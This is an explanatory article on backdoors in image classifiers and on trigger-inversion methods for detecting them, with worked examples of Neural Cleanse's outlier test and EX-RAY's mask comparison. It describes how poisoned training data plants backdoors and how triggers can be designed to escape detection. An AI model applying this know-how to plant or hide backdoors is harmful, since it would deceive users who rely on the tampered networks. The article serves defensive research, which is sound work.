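# Separating benign from backdoor features in trigger inversion

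## Backdoors in image classifiers and how trigger inversion looks for them

An image classifier is a neural network that takes a picture and returns one label from a fixed list, such as a digit, a type of traffic sign or a person's name. A backdoor is hidden behaviour that makes the network return a label an attacker chose in advance, the target label, for any picture that contains a particular pattern, the trigger. The network works normally on pictures without the trigger, so measuring its accuracy on ordinary pictures does not reveal the backdoor.

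A defender using trigger inversion takes the suspect network and a few ordinary pictures and searches for a change that makes the network give all of them the same label. If that change is the attacker's trigger, the defender learns that a backdoor exists and which label it targets, and can retrain the network to ignore the trigger. But the search can also find a pattern that has this effect for another reason, and telling such patterns from real triggers is the hard part of the subject.

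### How poisoned training data plants a backdoor

Many users lack the hardware to train a large network, so they pay someone else to train it or download a trained one. Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) pointed out in *BadNets* that both practices let an outsider control the weights the user receives. In their first scenario, the user sends a network design and a training set to an outside trainer, who returns the weights. In their second, the user downloads a network from a public repository and adapts it to a new task. In both, the user accepts the network if its accuracy on held-out images is high enough.

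An attacker can plant a backdoor with little control over training. *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2017) considers an insider who can only add a few images to the training set, and who knows neither the network nor the rest of the data. Around 50 such images, among some 600,000 genuine ones, created a backdoor in a face-recognition network that worked more than 90% of the time.

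To insert a backdoor, the attacker copies a small random part of the training images, adds the trigger to each copy, replaces the correct label with the target label, and mixes the copies into the normal data. Ordinary training on this mixture then produces the backdoor, because the loss is lowest for a network that classifies clean images correctly and outputs the target label whenever the trigger appears. Each poisoned pair is $(G_X(x), G_Y(y))$, where $G_X$ adds the trigger to image $x$ and $G_Y$ replaces its label $y$.

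An all-to-one attack assigns the same target label to every triggered image, so $G_Y(y) = y_t$. In an all-to-all attack, the new label depends on the original one, usually by $G_Y(y) = (y+1) \bmod K$ for $K$ classes. With ten digit classes, a triggered 3 becomes a 4 and a triggered 9 becomes a 0. A network with an all-to-all backdoor must still identify an image's true class to output the prescribed wrong label, so the backdoor uses the same features as normal classification.

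Gu and colleagues ran an all-to-all attack on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, with a few bright pixels in one corner as the trigger. The backdoored network erred on 0.48% of clean digits, against 0.50% for an honestly trained one, and gave the attacker's label to more than 99% of triggered digits. For traffic signs they used a yellow square the size of a Post-it note. The network read 90.3% of stop signs with the square as speed-limit signs, while its average accuracy on clean signs was 89.3%, against 90.0% for the honest network. (They also stuck a real Post-it on a stop sign near their office. The network called it a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence.)

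Gu and colleagues found three groups of neurons in the last convolutional layer of the traffic-sign networks that fired only when the trigger was present; the other neurons responded alike with and without it. Any attempt to separate benign from backdoor features depends on something like this being true. To test it, they multiplied the input weights of those neurons by a constant and then retrained the top layers for Swedish signs. With a factor of 20, accuracy on triggered Swedish signs fell from 61.6% to 45.1%, so the neurons do carry the backdoor. Accuracy on clean signs also fell, from 74.9% to 68.3%, which should not have happened if the neurons were silent on clean images. The separation was therefore imperfect, even for a trigger as simple as a yellow square.

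Two percentages measure how well a backdoor attack works. Benign accuracy (BA) is the share of clean test images the network classifies correctly. Attack success rate (ASR) is the share of triggered test images it classifies as the target label or, in an all-to-all attack, as the label that the attack's rule assigns. The attacker wants both to be high, while a good defence brings ASR close to zero and barely changes BA.

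### Six attacks

Later attacks differ from BadNets mainly in the trigger, and six of them recur in experiments on inversion. In *Towards Reliable and Efficient Backdoor Trigger Inversion via Decoupling Benign Features*, Xu, Huang and colleagues (2024) introduced BTI-DBF, an inversion method that works out the benign features first. They ran all six attacks on CIFAR-10, a set of 60,000 small colour photographs in ten classes.

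The BadNets attack stamps a fixed patch on the image, in these experiments a square of 2×2 pixels. The Blended attack, from Chen and colleagues, faintly mixes a whole second picture $k$ into the image $x$, giving $\alpha k + (1-\alpha)x$. Chen and colleagues tried a Hello Kitty cartoon and random noise for $k$; the CIFAR-10 experiments use noise with $\alpha = 0.1$.

The label-consistent attack poisons only images that already belong to the target class, so every label stays correct and inspecting the training set reveals no mismatch. Before adding the patch, the attack distorts these images with an adversarial perturbation (a small change computed to make a classifier err). This makes their natural features hard to learn, so the network relies on the patch instead.

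WaNet's trigger is a slight, smooth warping of the image, with no added pattern. The input-aware attack, IAD, computes a different trigger for each image. According to *BAN* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2024), IAD's designers also tested whether one image's trigger would work on another. BppAttack reduces the number of colour levels in the image and hides the loss with dithering, a fine scatter of pixel values.

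Xu and colleagues measured a BA between 92.8% and 94.7% for all six undefended networks. ASR was above 97% for five of them and 88.8% for the one backdoored with the label-consistent attack.

*UNICORN* (Wang, Mei and colleagues, 2023) sorts attacks by the space in which they alter the image. BadNets and Blended act on the pixels, WaNet on more abstract features, and BppAttack on the numerical representation of the colours. These categories predict rather well which backdoors the earliest inversion method misses.

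### What the defender has to work with

The defender has the finished network with all its weights, and can run it, compute gradients through it and retrain it. The defender also has a small set of correctly labelled clean images, which in the CIFAR-10 experiments is 5% of the training data, or 2,500 images. The defender has no poisoned images and does not know the trigger, the target label or whether a backdoor exists. Because inversion needs only the finished network, it applies whether the attacker poisoned the data or supplied the network, as Wang and colleagues note in *UNICORN*. Filtering the training set helps only if the attacker poisoned the data.

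Throwing the network away may not be practical, because a user may depend on that particular pre-trained network or no longer have the data to train another, as Wang, Yao and colleagues argue in *Neural Cleanse* (2019).

Much of the later work treats the network as two pieces, $f(x) = S_b(S_a(x))$. The feature extractor $S_a$ consists of the convolutional layers, and the classifier head $S_b$ consists of the fully connected layers after them. The outputs of $S_a$ are called features. In the small digit network that Gu and colleagues attacked, the convolutional layers and their pooling turn a 28×28-pixel image into 512 features, and two fully connected layers turn those into ten class scores. The head receives only the features, so a trigger can change the label only by changing them.

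### Neural Cleanse's search for a small trigger

Neural Cleanse does not use this split and works directly on pixels. In a clean network, getting every picture of a dog, ship or truck labeled "cat" takes a large change, because the pictures lie far from the region that the network labels "cat". In a backdoored network, adding the trigger to any picture gives it the target label, so the change needed is no larger than the trigger. If the attacker kept the trigger small to escape notice, the target label should need an abnormally small change compared with every other label.

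To measure this, Wang and colleagues solve the following problem for a candidate label $y_t$ over the clean images $x$:

$$\min_{m,\,t}\; L\big(f((1-m)\odot x + m\odot t),\; y_t\big) + \lambda\,|m|$$

Here $t$ is a pattern, a full image of colour values, and $m$ is a mask with one entry between 0 and 1 for each pixel position. This mask applies to the image, whereas the feature masks of later methods apply to $S_a(x)$. The sign $\odot$ means entry-by-entry multiplication. Where $m$ is 1, the pattern replaces the pixel; where it is 0, the pixel is unchanged; and values in between mix the two. The real BadNets mask contains only zeros and ones, but allowing fractions during inversion lets gradient descent adjust the mask gradually.

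The first term is the cross-entropy loss, which is small when the network gives the altered images the label $y_t$. The second is the sum of the mask's entries, which penalises every pixel the pattern touches. Without this penalty, if $y_t$ were "cat", setting $m$ to 1 everywhere and letting $t$ be a photograph of a cat would be a useless solution that replaces every image with the photograph. The weight $\lambda$ sets the balance between the terms, and Wang and colleagues adjust it during the optimisation so that more than 99% of the clean images still switch to $y_t$. The result is roughly the smallest patch that switches nearly all of them.

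The defender does not know the target label, so they must run the procedure once for each class. This is quick with ten classes, but a face network with 1,283 labels took 14.6 seconds per label, or 5.2 hours in total. Wang and colleagues cut this to 1.3 hours by running every search for a few iterations, then finishing only those for the 100 most promising labels and another 100 chosen at random for comparison.

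### The outlier test

The defender now has one mask size per class and must decide whether any of them is suspiciously small. In an invented example, the sizes for a ten-class network are 62, 58, 71, 65, 60, 68, 55, 64, 66 and 14. The last is much smaller than the others, and the test measures how unusual it is.

The median of the ten is 63. The distances from 63 are 1, 5, 8, 2, 3, 5, 8, 1, 3 and 49, and their median, the median absolute deviation, is 4. Multiplying it by 1.4826 gives 5.93, which estimates the standard deviation if the data come from a normal distribution. Each class's score, which Wang and colleagues call the anomaly index, is its distance divided by 5.93.

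| Class | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mask size | 62 | 58 | 71 | 65 | 60 | 68 | 55 | 64 | 66 | 14 |
| Distance from median | 1 | 5 | 8 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 8 | 1 | 3 | 49 |
| Score | 0.2 | 0.8 | 1.3 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 1.3 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 8.3 |

The threshold is a score of 2. If the values are normally distributed, a score above 2 marks an outlier with more than 95% probability. The test considers only classes whose masks are smaller than the median, because an unusually large mask is not evidence of a shortcut. Class 9 scores 8.3 and no other class scores near 2, so the test flags class 9 as the target of a backdoor.

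The method uses medians because an outlier can distort the mean and standard deviation. For the same ten numbers, the 14 lowers the mean to 58.3 and raises the standard deviation to 15.4, so class 9 would score only 2.9. With two or three infected classes, the distortion would be worse.

### How well it works

Wang and colleagues tried the method on six infected networks. Four had BadNets-style white squares as triggers, and two had triggers from the Trojan Attack, which designs its trigger to activate chosen neurons as strongly as possible. Every infected network scored above 3 and every clean counterpart below 2. The method also flagged uninfected labels in two of the infected networks, one label in a Trojan network and 23 in the face network. A normal distribution would put about 29 of the face network's 1,283 labels beyond the threshold by chance, so 23 is perhaps not surprising, though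 the clean version of that network had none. Wang and colleagues interpret the flagged labels as more vulnerable than the rest, which may also be right.

The recovered patterns do not exactly match the attacker's triggers. For the digit network, the reconstructed mask had size 12, while the true square had size 16. For one Trojan network, the mask had size 311, while the true trigger had size 3,481, and it sat in a different part of the image. Wang and colleagues give two explanations. The network may not have learned the exact trigger, and the penalty on mask size removes every pixel the backdoor does not need.

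Wang and colleagues then compared the neurons in the second-to-last layer that respond most to the trigger. In the digit network, their average activation was 1.19 on clean images, 4.20 with the reconstructed trigger and 4.74 with the real one, a close match. In the Trojan network, the figures were 2.14, 8.10 and 17.11. The reconstructed trigger still activates the backdoor there, but it doesn't closely resemble the real one in either pixels or activations. This hardly matters for the label test, but it matters more for repairs that rely on the reconstructed trigger, such as their retraining step.

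The outlier test also fails when the trigger is large or many labels have backdoors. On a traffic-sign network with 43 labels and 32×32-pixel images, the infected label no longer stood out once the white square used as the trigger grew beyond 14×14 pixels, and detection became very difficult once more than eight labels had backdoors. Finding a trigger that works only on images of one source class requires a separate search for each pair of source and target classes. An all-to-all backdoor should therefore also be hard to detect, because every label is a target and the trigger moves only one class of images to each.

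The formula can only represent a fixed pattern laid over the pixels. It represents a Blended trigger exactly, with every mask entry set to 0.1, but it cannot represent WaNet's warping, because no single $m$ and $t$ can shift the contents of every image. In 50 trials per attack on CIFAR-10, Xu and colleagues found that Neural Cleanse identified the right target label every time for BadNets, Blended and the label-consistent attack, but only 16% of the time for WaNet, 18% for IAD and 16% for BppAttack. Random guessing among the ten classes would be right 10% of the time.

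All 50 trials used backdoored networks, so these percentages don't measure false alarms. False alarms are also a risk, because a natural feature of a class can satisfy the objective as well as a backdoor trigger can, if it is a small pattern that moves every image to that class.

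## Why inversion often returns something other than the backdoor

Any small change that sends most images to one label satisfies the Neural Cleanse objective, whether or not poisoning is the reason it works.

Suppose a CIFAR-10 network has a backdoor that sends every image with a white square to "airplane". The white square satisfies the inversion objective for "airplane". A small picture of a wing might also satisfy it if the network relies heavily on wings to recognise airplanes, an example from *Universal Soldier* (Xu, Ersoy and colleagues, 2023). A universal adversarial perturbation, one small change that makes a network misclassify most images, might satisfy it too. The square works only because an attacker planted it, but a clean network can also be sensitive to wings and universal perturbations. *BEAGLE* (2023), a paper on backdoor forensics, describes trigger inversion as a search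 for universal perturbations that flip clean images to a target class.

### Where universal perturbations come from

An ordinary adversarial perturbation fits one image, and an attacker has to compute a new one for the next. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2016), in *Universal adversarial perturbations*, looked for a single vector $v$ that works on most images:

$$\|v\|_p \le \xi \quad\text{and}\quad \Pr_x\big(\hat{k}(x+v)\neq\hat{k}(x)\big)\ge 1-\delta$$

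Here $\hat{k}(x)$ is the label the network gives to image $x$, $\xi$ limits the size of the change, and $1-\delta$ is the share of images whose label must change. The algorithm starts with $v=0$ and goes through a set of sample images. Whenever adding $v$ doesn't change an image's label, the algorithm computes the smallest extra change that pushes the image over the decision boundary, adds it to $v$, and shrinks $v$ if it is too large. It repeats this until enough images change label.

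In tests on six normally trained classifiers for ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, universal perturbations changed the predicted label of between 77.8% and 93.7% of the 50,000 validation images, depending on the network. No pixel value changed by more than 10, where the largest value in a typical image is about 250. For one network, a perturbation computed from only 500 images, one for every two classes, fooled the network on more than 30% of new images. So the few clean images that a defender uses for inversion may also be enough to find a universal perturbation.

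Clean networks have this weakness because their decision boundaries follow a similar pattern around very different images. For each image, the smallest label-changing perturbation points to the nearest part of the boundary. If these directions were unrelated across images, no small vector could change the label of most images. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues collected the directions into a matrix and found that most of them lie close to a low-dimensional subspace. A random vector from the subspace spanned by the 100 main directions fooled the network on nearly 38% of new images, compared with 10% for a random vector of the same length from the whole image space and 85% for the universal perturbation. The researchers present the shared subspace as only a partial explanation, which seems right given the gap between 38% and 85%.

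Many different perturbations work on the same network. Five runs with the sample images in different orders gave five nearly perpendicular vectors. The algorithm doesn't specify which wrong label an image should get, yet most images ended up in a few "dominant" labels, perhaps because those labels occupy large regions of image space. This is a problem for defenders because a clean network with a dominant label has one label that is easy to reach from any image, just as a backdoored network does.

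Retraining does not remove the weakness either. After five epochs of fine-tuning on perturbed images, a newly computed perturbation still fooled one of the networks on 76.2% of images, down from 93.7%. After a second round, the figure was 80.0%.

Inversion aims at a chosen label, so the closer comparison is with targeted universal perturbations. Park, Wei and colleagues (2021), in *On Distinctive Properties of Universal Perturbations*, computed these by minimising

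$$\min_{\|\delta\|_p\le\varepsilon}\; \mathbb{E}_x\big[L(f(x+\delta),\,y_t)\big]$$

This is the first term of the Neural Cleanse objective, with a limit on the size of the added pattern $\delta$ in place of the mask. On a ten-class version of ImageNet, the resulting patterns contained recognisable pieces of the target class, such as birds, the heads of dogs and cats, and the outlines of cars. Park and colleagues cut 64 random patches out of a pattern and tested each alone. The patches with the highest attack success rate looked most like the target class.

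Natural features and universal perturbations therefore overlap, and a targeted perturbation partly resembles a faint image of the class. But it contains fairly little of what makes the class recognisable. Park and colleagues trained new networks on images whose only connection to their labels was an added universal perturbation, and the best network reached 23.2% accuracy on normal images. Guessing would give 10%, and the same experiment with ordinary adversarial perturbations gave 74.5%.

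### Natural features that work as triggers

*Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* (Tao, Wang and colleagues, 2022) reports 315 "natural backdoors" in 56 networks downloaded from the internet, most of them image classifiers and all trained without poisoning. A natural backdoor is a fixed transformation that makes a network give most inputs the same label without changing what a person would call them. In one ImageNet classifier, a patch of about 22×22 pixels, 0.9% of the image, produced the target label on 93.82% of the validation images. The patch that an attacker had planted in a comparable network covered 4.6% of the image.

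Patches that act as triggers on clean models are common. Tao and colleagues tried five or six random target labels on each of 20 clean CIFAR-10 classifiers. The best patches, one per classifier, had an average success rate of 88.3%, and none fell below 75%. Natural versions of WaNet's warping averaged only 31.5%, presumably because real photographs do not contain such warps. So the risk of mistaking a natural feature for a trigger is highest for patches, which are also the triggers that inversion handles best.

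Researchers have traced natural backdoors mainly to the training data. They used 100 images to build triggers that worked on three CIFAR-10 networks at once, then tried them on five networks with other architectures. Most still succeeded on more than 70% of images. The networks also had different training procedures but shared the same training set, so the triggers probably exploit regularities in the images.

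Tao and colleagues regard natural and planted backdoors as equally dangerous, since an attacker can exploit either. On that view, an alarm on a clean network isn't really false. But a user needs to tell the two apart to know whether a supplier tampered with the network. The difference also matters for repairing a backdoored network, because retraining it to ignore a natural patch may leave the planted trigger working. The EX-RAY paper, which introduced a method for telling the two apart, reports many false positives from natural backdoors.

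### A false alarm in the outlier test

The ten invented mask sizes from the earlier example show how this misleads the outlier test. Suppose the network is clean, but class 9 has a distinctive feature that moves other images into that class with a mask of size 35 instead of 14. The median is still 63 and the median absolute deviation is still 4, so the scale is still 5.93. Class 9 lies 28 below the median, so its score is 28/5.93 = 4.7. This is far above the threshold of 2, so the test wrongly reports a backdoor.

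In this example, any class with a mask smaller than about 51 would be flagged. A threshold of 5 would clear the network, but it might well have missed some of the infected networks in the Neural Cleanse experiments, which all scored above 3. The score measures how easy a class is to reach, but not why.

A natural feature can also hide a real backdoor. *Improving the Sensitivity of Backdoor Detectors via Class Subspace Orthogonalization* (2025) points out that the true target class's detection score comes from both the trigger and the class's own features, while other classes' scores come from their own features alone. If another class has very strong features, its score can rival the target's, and the defender may identify the wrong class as the target.

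### What reversed triggers look like

*Universal Soldier* detects backdoors with a method called USB, which computes a targeted universal perturbation for each class and then refines it into a mask and a pattern. The search therefore starts from directions to which the network is already sensitive. In one CIFAR-10 network with a BadNets backdoor, the reversed trigger for the target class had a size of 4.49, compared with an average of 53.76 for the other nine classes.

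To see what these patterns depict, Xu, Ersoy and colleagues trained a small digit classifier with a BadNets backdoor whose target was the digit 1. They dropped the penalty on mask size so that the search could find the most powerful features, and ran it for all ten digits. The reversed patterns showed distinctive features of the digit itself for the nine clean digits, and the trigger for the digit 1.

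This is expected, because a clean class has no shortcut, so inversion can only get its label by adding the class's own features. For the target class, inversion can use both the class's own features and the trigger, and on simple images the trigger is stronger. The evidence is thin, though, because it comes from one network, the easiest of the standard datasets, and a judgement by eye of what ten small pictures show.

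With more complicated data, some natural features become strong enough that a change about as small as a trigger can flip an image's predicted class. Xu, Ersoy and colleagues tested 50 clean digit networks and 50 clean CIFAR-10 networks of one design, and no method raised a false alarm. On 15 clean traffic-sign networks with 43 classes, Neural Cleanse and USB each raised three false alarms, and TABOR, which also searches for a small mask and pattern, raised two.

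Stronger natural features are probably not the only cause. With 43 classes instead of ten, the smallest mask is more likely to look unusual by chance. USB also had only 300 images, fewer than ten per traffic sign, and Xu, Ersoy and colleagues blame this for its mistakes on this dataset. But Neural Cleanse and TABOR used the entire training set and raised about as many false alarms, so a shortage of images can't be the main cause.

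Natural features may also explain some missed backdoors. Of 100 CIFAR-10 networks with BadNets backdoors, Neural Cleanse wrongly classified seven as clean, and USB did so for two. Xu, Ersoy and colleagues believe that Neural Cleanse had found a feature of the class in these cases, and they show an example.

### Approximating the backdoor's features first

FeatureRE and UNICORN try to avoid such mistakes by looking for the backdoor in the network's features as well as in the pixels. But backdoor features appear only on triggered images, which the defender does not have. To create substitutes, the defender must guess what kind of change the attacker made and which label it produces. The search needs the first guess to know what to optimise and the second to have a target label. Because the defender does not know the label, both methods run a separate search for every class, as Neural Cleanse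 does.

*Rethinking the Reverse-engineering of Trojan Triggers* (2022), the paper behind FeatureRE, assumes that all triggered images share the same values in some of their features. If $a$ stands for an image's features, triggered images should lie on or near the set

$$H=\{a \mid m\odot a = m\odot t\}$$

where the mask $m$ and the pattern $t$ now apply to features. FeatureRE alternately adjusts a function that alters the images, so that their features fall near $H$, and the mask itself, whose size it limits.

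UNICORN assumes that the trigger becomes a simple mask and pattern after some reversible transformation $\phi$ of the image:

$$\tilde{x}=\phi^{-1}\big((1-m)\odot\phi(x)+m\odot t\big)$$

For BadNets, $\phi$ leaves the image unchanged. For other attacks, UNICORN has to find $\phi$, and it approximates $\phi$ and its inverse with two neural networks. In the *UNICORN* paper, Wang and colleagues warn that inverting the trigger directly will yield "general transformations which are not specific to the injected backdoor". They therefore also require the classifier head to give the target label for a mixture that takes about a tenth of its features from an altered image and the rest from a different clean image.

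This condition excludes changes that work only together with the original image's features. But a natural feature strong enough to decide the label by itself would also meet it, while an all-to-all backdoor would not, because its label depends on the original class. UNICORN's reconstructed triggers had an average success rate of 95.6% across eight attacks, but this is weak evidence that they match the real ones, because planted triggers, natural patches and universal perturbations can all have high success rates.

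In the BTI-DBF paper, Xu, Huang and colleagues compared reconstructed triggers with real ones on a network with an IAD backdoor. They plotted the images' features with t-SNE, which maps vectors to two dimensions and places similar ones close together. Images altered by FeatureRE and UNICORN lay clearly apart from those poisoned with the real trigger. They attribute this to the assumed form of the trigger, which is plausible because IAD's triggers differ from image to image. t-SNE shows neighbours more reliably than distances, and this plot covers only one attack, so the paper's numerical comparison is better evidence of the size of the gap.

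### Priors on what a trigger looks like

The other common remedy is a prior, an assumption about what triggers look like that the search uses to reject other solutions. Neural Cleanse's prior is that triggers are small, but natural patches can be small too. The natural patch that Tao and colleagues found in a clean network was a fifth of the size of the planted one they compared it with, so a preference for small patches would favour the natural one.

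A smoothness prior penalises differences between neighbouring pixels, which rules out patterns that look like random noise. But targeted universal perturbations contain recognisable shapes, and parts of them may remain despite the penalty. The penalty would also count against a real trigger that is noisy, such as the random noise used in the Blended attack on CIFAR-10.

Sun and Kolter (2023), in *Single Image Backdoor Inversion via Robust Smoothed Classifiers*, smooth the classifier instead of adding complex penalties on the pattern, though they still limit the size of the change. Their method, SmoothInv, uses random noise to build a version of the network that is robust to small perturbations, then searches for a trigger on that version. Fragile perturbations stop working on this version, which leaves the robust patterns. From a single clean image, SmoothInv recovered triggers with success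 rates close to 100% on backdoored ImageNet classifiers. The approach seems to suit patches best. In later tests reported in *DISTIL* (Mirzaei, Taghavi and colleagues, 2025), SmoothInv distinguished clean CIFAR-10 networks from backdoored ones with 86.3% accuracy for BadNets but 68.9% for WaNet.

DISTIL has the most elaborate prior of these methods. It uses a diffusion model, a network trained on millions of pictures to turn random noise into a realistic image in many small steps. At each step $s$, DISTIL changes the average of the model's next image from $\mu(x_s)$ to

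$$\tilde{\mu}(x_s)=\mu(x_s)+\Sigma\,\nabla_{x_s}\log\frac{f(y_t\mid x_s)}{f(y_{\text{src}}\mid x_s)}+\lambda_1\eta_s$$

The gradient term pushes the image towards the target label $y_t$ and away from a source label $y_{\text{src}}$, according to the suspect network $f$. The factor $\Sigma$ is the variance of the diffusion step, and $\eta_s$ is small random noise added to discourage fragile perturbations. After 50 steps, DISTIL keeps the result as a candidate trigger if the suspect network gives it the target label with probability at least 0.95. Otherwise it tries again, up to five times.

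DISTIL then adds the candidate to held-out images of the source class and measures how far the network's confidence moves from the source label to the target label. The highest value over all pairs of labels is the network's score, and a high score indicates a backdoor. The search needs no clean images, but the scoring does.

Mirzaei and colleagues report that their method, DISTIL, distinguished clean from backdoored networks with an average accuracy of 88.5% on BackdoorBench, a collection of networks with many types of backdoor. On CIFAR-10, DISTIL was more accurate than BTI-DBF on the IAD attack (93.2% versus 79.2%) but slightly less accurate on WaNet (84.4% versus 86.8%).

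DISTIL did less well on TrojAI, a competition run by the US intelligence research agency IARPA. The table compares it with K-Arm, a patch-based search that focuses on the most promising classes. The last two rows come from a separate test in which both versions could use clean images, and one searched the pixels directly instead of using a diffusion model.

| Accuracy (%) by TrojAI round | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 11 |
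|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DISTIL | 83.1 | 82.9 | 79.5 | 78.4 | 84.6 | 80.4 |
| K-Arm | 91.3 | 90.0 | 76.4 | 82.0 | 79.3 | 61.7 |
| DISTIL with clean images | 84.5 | 83.6 | 82.4 | 81.8 | 86.0 | 83.9 |
| The same, searching pixels | 74.5 | 73.0 | 65.2 | 64.9 | 60.5 | 57.4 |

K-Arm won three of the six rounds, and its average of 80.1% is close to DISTIL's 81.4%. Mirzaei and colleagues explain that the triggers in these rounds are mostly patches, as K-Arm assumes. The diffusion prior helps DISTIL, since removing it lowered the score by 10 points in round 0 and by more than 26 in round 11. Removing the random noise from the standard version lowered the score by 1 to 4 points. On object detectors, DISTIL reached only 63.7%, though no other method exceeded 54.3%.

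Accuracy combines false alarms with missed backdoors, so these figures don't show how often DISTIL mistakes a natural feature for a trigger. Another experiment, on backdoored traffic-sign networks, gives some idea. The class with the highest score was the true target 72.0% of the time, so in the other 28.0% of cases, a pattern for another class scored higher than the best one DISTIL found for the true target.

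### What a prior can and cannot tell apart

A diffusion prior can filter out adversarial noise because noise doesn't look like a realistic image, but natural features do. A picture of a wing is realistic, and the suspect network may well label it "airplane" with a probability above 0.95. DISTIL relies on the score to separate such a feature from a planted trigger. Mirzaei and colleagues accept that clean networks learn natural shortcuts but assume that they react to them much less strongly than backdoored networks react to triggers. The 88.5% average suggests that this is often true, though some natural patches work on more than 90% of images, which suggests that it isn't always.

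Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) show in *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* that, without assumptions about the structure of the training data, a backdoor is indistinguishable from a feature that occurs naturally in it. Suppose a photo agency's watermark appears on many of the airplane pictures in a dataset and on no others, so a network learns to label anything with the watermark "airplane". An attacker who stamped the same watermark on the same pictures would have produced an identical dataset and, with the same training, an identical network, so no test on the network could determine whether there had been an attack.

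Khaddaj and colleagues get around this by assuming that the backdoor is the strongest feature in the training data, and they base a detection method with guarantees on that assumption. Assuming that the trigger is small, smooth or realistic is a similar approach. Such assumptions work when they match the attacker's trigger, but an attacker who knows them can choose a trigger that violates them. According to *Isolate Trigger* (2025), more attacks now hide the trigger among the features of the source image, and imprecise inversion tends to recover those features instead of the trigger. The *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026) finds trigger inversion quite effective in certain scenarios, but lists triggers designed to look like benign patterns among the cases that are difficult for it.

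## Comparing a candidate trigger with the class's own features

A defender can use clean images to find which features the network uses for each class, then compare a candidate trigger with those features, without assuming that triggers are small, smooth or realistic. If a candidate for "airplane" changes the same features that set airplanes apart from other classes, it is probably a natural feature of the class, such as a wing. If it changes features that airplanes don't have, an attacker probably planted it. EX-RAY runs this test after an inversion method has returned a candidate, while Class Subspace Orthogonalization (CSO) builds it into the search.

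### Finding what separates two classes

*EX-RAY* (Liu, Shen and colleagues, 2021) describes a clean TrojAI network with two classes of synthetic traffic sign, both blue octagons, which differ only in a small symbol at the centre. Liu, Shen and colleagues tested the network with ABS, an inversion method that stimulates individual neurons to guess likely target labels and then optimises a small patch for each. ABS found a patch that made the network classify images of one sign as the other, and the patch resembled the other sign's symbol. Both ABS and Neural Cleanse reported a backdoor, because the natural difference between the two classes is as small as a planted trigger.

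EX-RAY takes such a patch as its input. It compares two classes: the source class, whose images the patch moves, and the target class, where they end up. It cuts the network at the second-to-last convolutional layer into a first part $g$ and a second part $h$, so that $f(x)=h(g(x))$. The output of $g$ is a stack of feature maps, each a grid of numbers from one filter. EX-RAY then looks for a mask $M$, with one entry between 0 and 1 per map, that meets two conditions for a source image $x_s$ and a target image $x_t$:

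$$h\big(M\odot g(x_t)+(1-M)\odot g(x_s)\big)=y_t$$

$$h\big(M\odot g(x_s)+(1-M)\odot g(x_t)\big)=y_{\text{src}}$$

The first condition requires the network to return the target label $y_t$ when the marked maps are copied from the target image into the source image. The second requires the source label $y_{\text{src}}$ when the same maps are copied from the source image into the target image. If the network classifies both images correctly, a mask of ones always meets both conditions because it swaps all their features. EX-RAY therefore looks for the mask with the smallest sum of entries that meets them.

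*Complex Backdoor Detection by Symmetric Feature Differencing* (Liu, Shen et al., 2022), a later conference version of the work, explains this with a face-recognition network and two people who differ only in their noses. Swapping the noses swaps the labels. Swapping the mouths as well gives the same result, so the smallest mask leaves them out. If swapping noses is not quite enough, the mask can give the mouth an entry of 0.5, which mixes the two mouths equally.

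The optimisation starts with every mask entry at 1 and minimises the sum of the entries plus two cross-entropy losses, one per condition. Each loss has a large weight while it is above a threshold and a small weight once it falls below, so the search restores a broken condition first and otherwise shrinks the mask. Pairing every image with every other across two classes of ten would give 100 pairs, so EX-RAY shuffles both sets and uses ten pairs that cover each image once.

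The first condition finds the target class's strong features. A patch can also change an image's label by suppressing features of the source class, and only the second condition finds those. In one clean network, Liu and colleagues used the first condition alone to compute one mask for the difference between the classes and another for a natural trigger. The masks shared only one entry, so the trigger looked planted. With both conditions, the masks overlapped heavily.

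### Comparing the two masks

EX-RAY computes one mask, $M_1$, from clean source images and clean target images. It computes another, $M_2$, from the source images and the same images with the candidate trigger added. $M_1$ marks what distinguishes the classes, and $M_2$ marks what the trigger changes. The trigger counts as natural if

$$\sum_i \min(M_1[i],M_2[i]) \;>\; \beta\,\min\Big(\sum_i M_1[i],\;\sum_i M_2[i]\Big)$$

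The left side is the overlap between the masks, and the right side is a fraction $\beta$ (0.8 by default) of the smaller mask. Here is an invented example with five feature maps and two candidate triggers.

| Feature map | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Sum | Overlap with $M_1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $M_1$, the class difference | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 2.5 | |
| $M_2$ for candidate A | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
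| $M_2$ for candidate B | 1 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0 | 0 | 2.0 | 0.2 |

The smaller mask has size 2.0 in both cases, so a candidate counts as natural only if the overlap exceeds 1.6. Candidate A meets this threshold. Candidate B works almost entirely through maps that don't distinguish the classes, so EX-RAY classifies it as planted. EX-RAY classifies a network as backdoored if any of its candidates is planted.

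Random pairing and a small number of clean images can make the two masks differ even for a natural trigger. EX-RAY therefore also swaps their roles. It copies the maps in $M_1$ between plain and triggered source images, and the maps in $M_2$ between source and target images. If the labels swap as expected for more than 80% of the images in each direction, EX-RAY treats the masks as equivalent and the trigger as natural.

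### False alarms before and after

Liu and colleagues tested EX-RAY on networks from TrojAI rounds 2 to 4 and on a small set of ImageNet networks. In TrojAI, the planted triggers were either polygons stamped on the sign or Instagram filters applied to the whole picture. ABS generated the candidate triggers. They set its limit on trigger size high so that it would miss few planted triggers, but this also produces many natural triggers.

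| Networks (backdoored / clean) | ABS: backdoors found | ABS: false alarms | With EX-RAY: backdoors found | With EX-RAY: false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Round 2, polygons (276 / 552) | 254 | 218 | 198 | 19 |
| Round 2, filters (276 / 552) | 260 | 293 | 204 | 32 |
| Round 3, polygons (252 / 504) | 235 | 208 | 200 | 46 |
| Round 3, filters (252 / 504) | 213 | 334 | 149 | 39 |
| Round 4, polygons (143 / 504) | 137 | 355 | 105 | 53 |
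| Round 4, filters (361 / 504) | 331 | 376 | 242 | 46 |
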